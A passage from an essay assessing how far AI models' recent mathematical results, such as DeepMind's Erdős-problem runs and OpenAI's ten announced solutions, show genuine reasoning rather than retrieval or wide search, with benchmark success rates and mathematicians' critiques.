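The number of attempts behind the famous successes is unknown. Willison (2026) notes that when OpenAI announced the ten results, it didn't say how many other problems Astra had failed to solve. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Lists of problems that researchers fix in advance give a better estimate of the success rate.

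| Test | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open | 4 new solutions, 9 old ones found |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | 9 solved |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 research questions | More than half solved |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 problems in several areas | Best known result improved on 23, matched on 36 |

DeepMind's agent solved about 2.5% of the 353 problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The January run had produced new solutions to about 0.6% of its 700 conjectures. The difference is a poor measure of progress, because DeepMind considered only problems that people had already written in formal logic.

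Mathematicians chose First Proof's questions so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data, which makes it a good test against memorisation. But its much higher rate also needs cautious interpretation, because the teams gave their models varying amounts of human help. AlphaEvolve is further from an unaided reasoning model, because it repeatedly alters and selects computer programs that a language model writes.

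Even these rates don't represent mathematics as a whole. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, says that the goal of many of his research questions is to find a good formula or a helpful description of an object, and that models have trouble with such open-ended requests. He thinks their success rate is quite low on problems that one has reason to believe are hard.

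Pixton also describes a model's proof, which had four main steps. The first contained a useful observation that he hadn't made. The other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and after several days he replaced them with his own argument.

Willison notes that OpenAI's public repository for the ten August results includes Lean versions. A Lean proof can rule out mistakes of the kind Pixton found, if the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. It can't show whether the theorem is interesting, how many attempts the model made, or whether a similar argument already existed.

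### Retrieval, search and long arguments

The unit distance proof is hard to explain as retrieval of a stored solution. Its parts were in the literature, but no one had published this use of them. The model's first version was also more complicated than necessary. It used several primes where one is enough, and a type of field tower that the mathematicians found slightly harder to work with. A model that had copied a finished argument would probably have written a simpler one. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could still describe how the model recalled each part, but it would not explain how the model combined them.

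Some of the other results are weaker evidence of reasoning. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so a wide search with a simple test at the end might be enough to find one. The unit distance construction has no such quick test. According to Scientific American, the model generated hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, so to reach a correct proof it had to avoid serious errors or find and repair them. Doing so is better evidence of a reliable way of working than a high score on short problems, at least in a subject the model knows well.

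Cost may help to show whether a model searched widely or chose its approaches well. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that OpenAI's announcement of the ten results put the price of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison took to be the cost per problem. That is too little to pay for trying a billion serious approaches, so the model must have chosen fairly well among them. But the figure may not include failed runs on the same problems, which would matter a great deal to this inference.

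The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model uses skills it already has. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that presented the problem as easier than it was. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the orchestration account. Such a prompt adds no mathematics, so the model apparently had the necessary skills all along but used them only when the problem was presented as easier.

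OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant ideas will also be valuable in biology, physics and engineering. That may be true, but a mathematical proof can't establish it, because OpenAI may have trained the model on large amounts of mathematics, and nobody outside the company knows how much it trained the model on anything else.

Gowers proposes a more direct way to separate search from insight. Researchers could give a carefully designed set of problems to less powerful models that have been shielded from part of the mathematical literature. If such a model found an idea that seemed to require deep thought, the idea would be less likely to have come from a human paper. He notes that even a very surprising idea from the newest models may have been in their training data.
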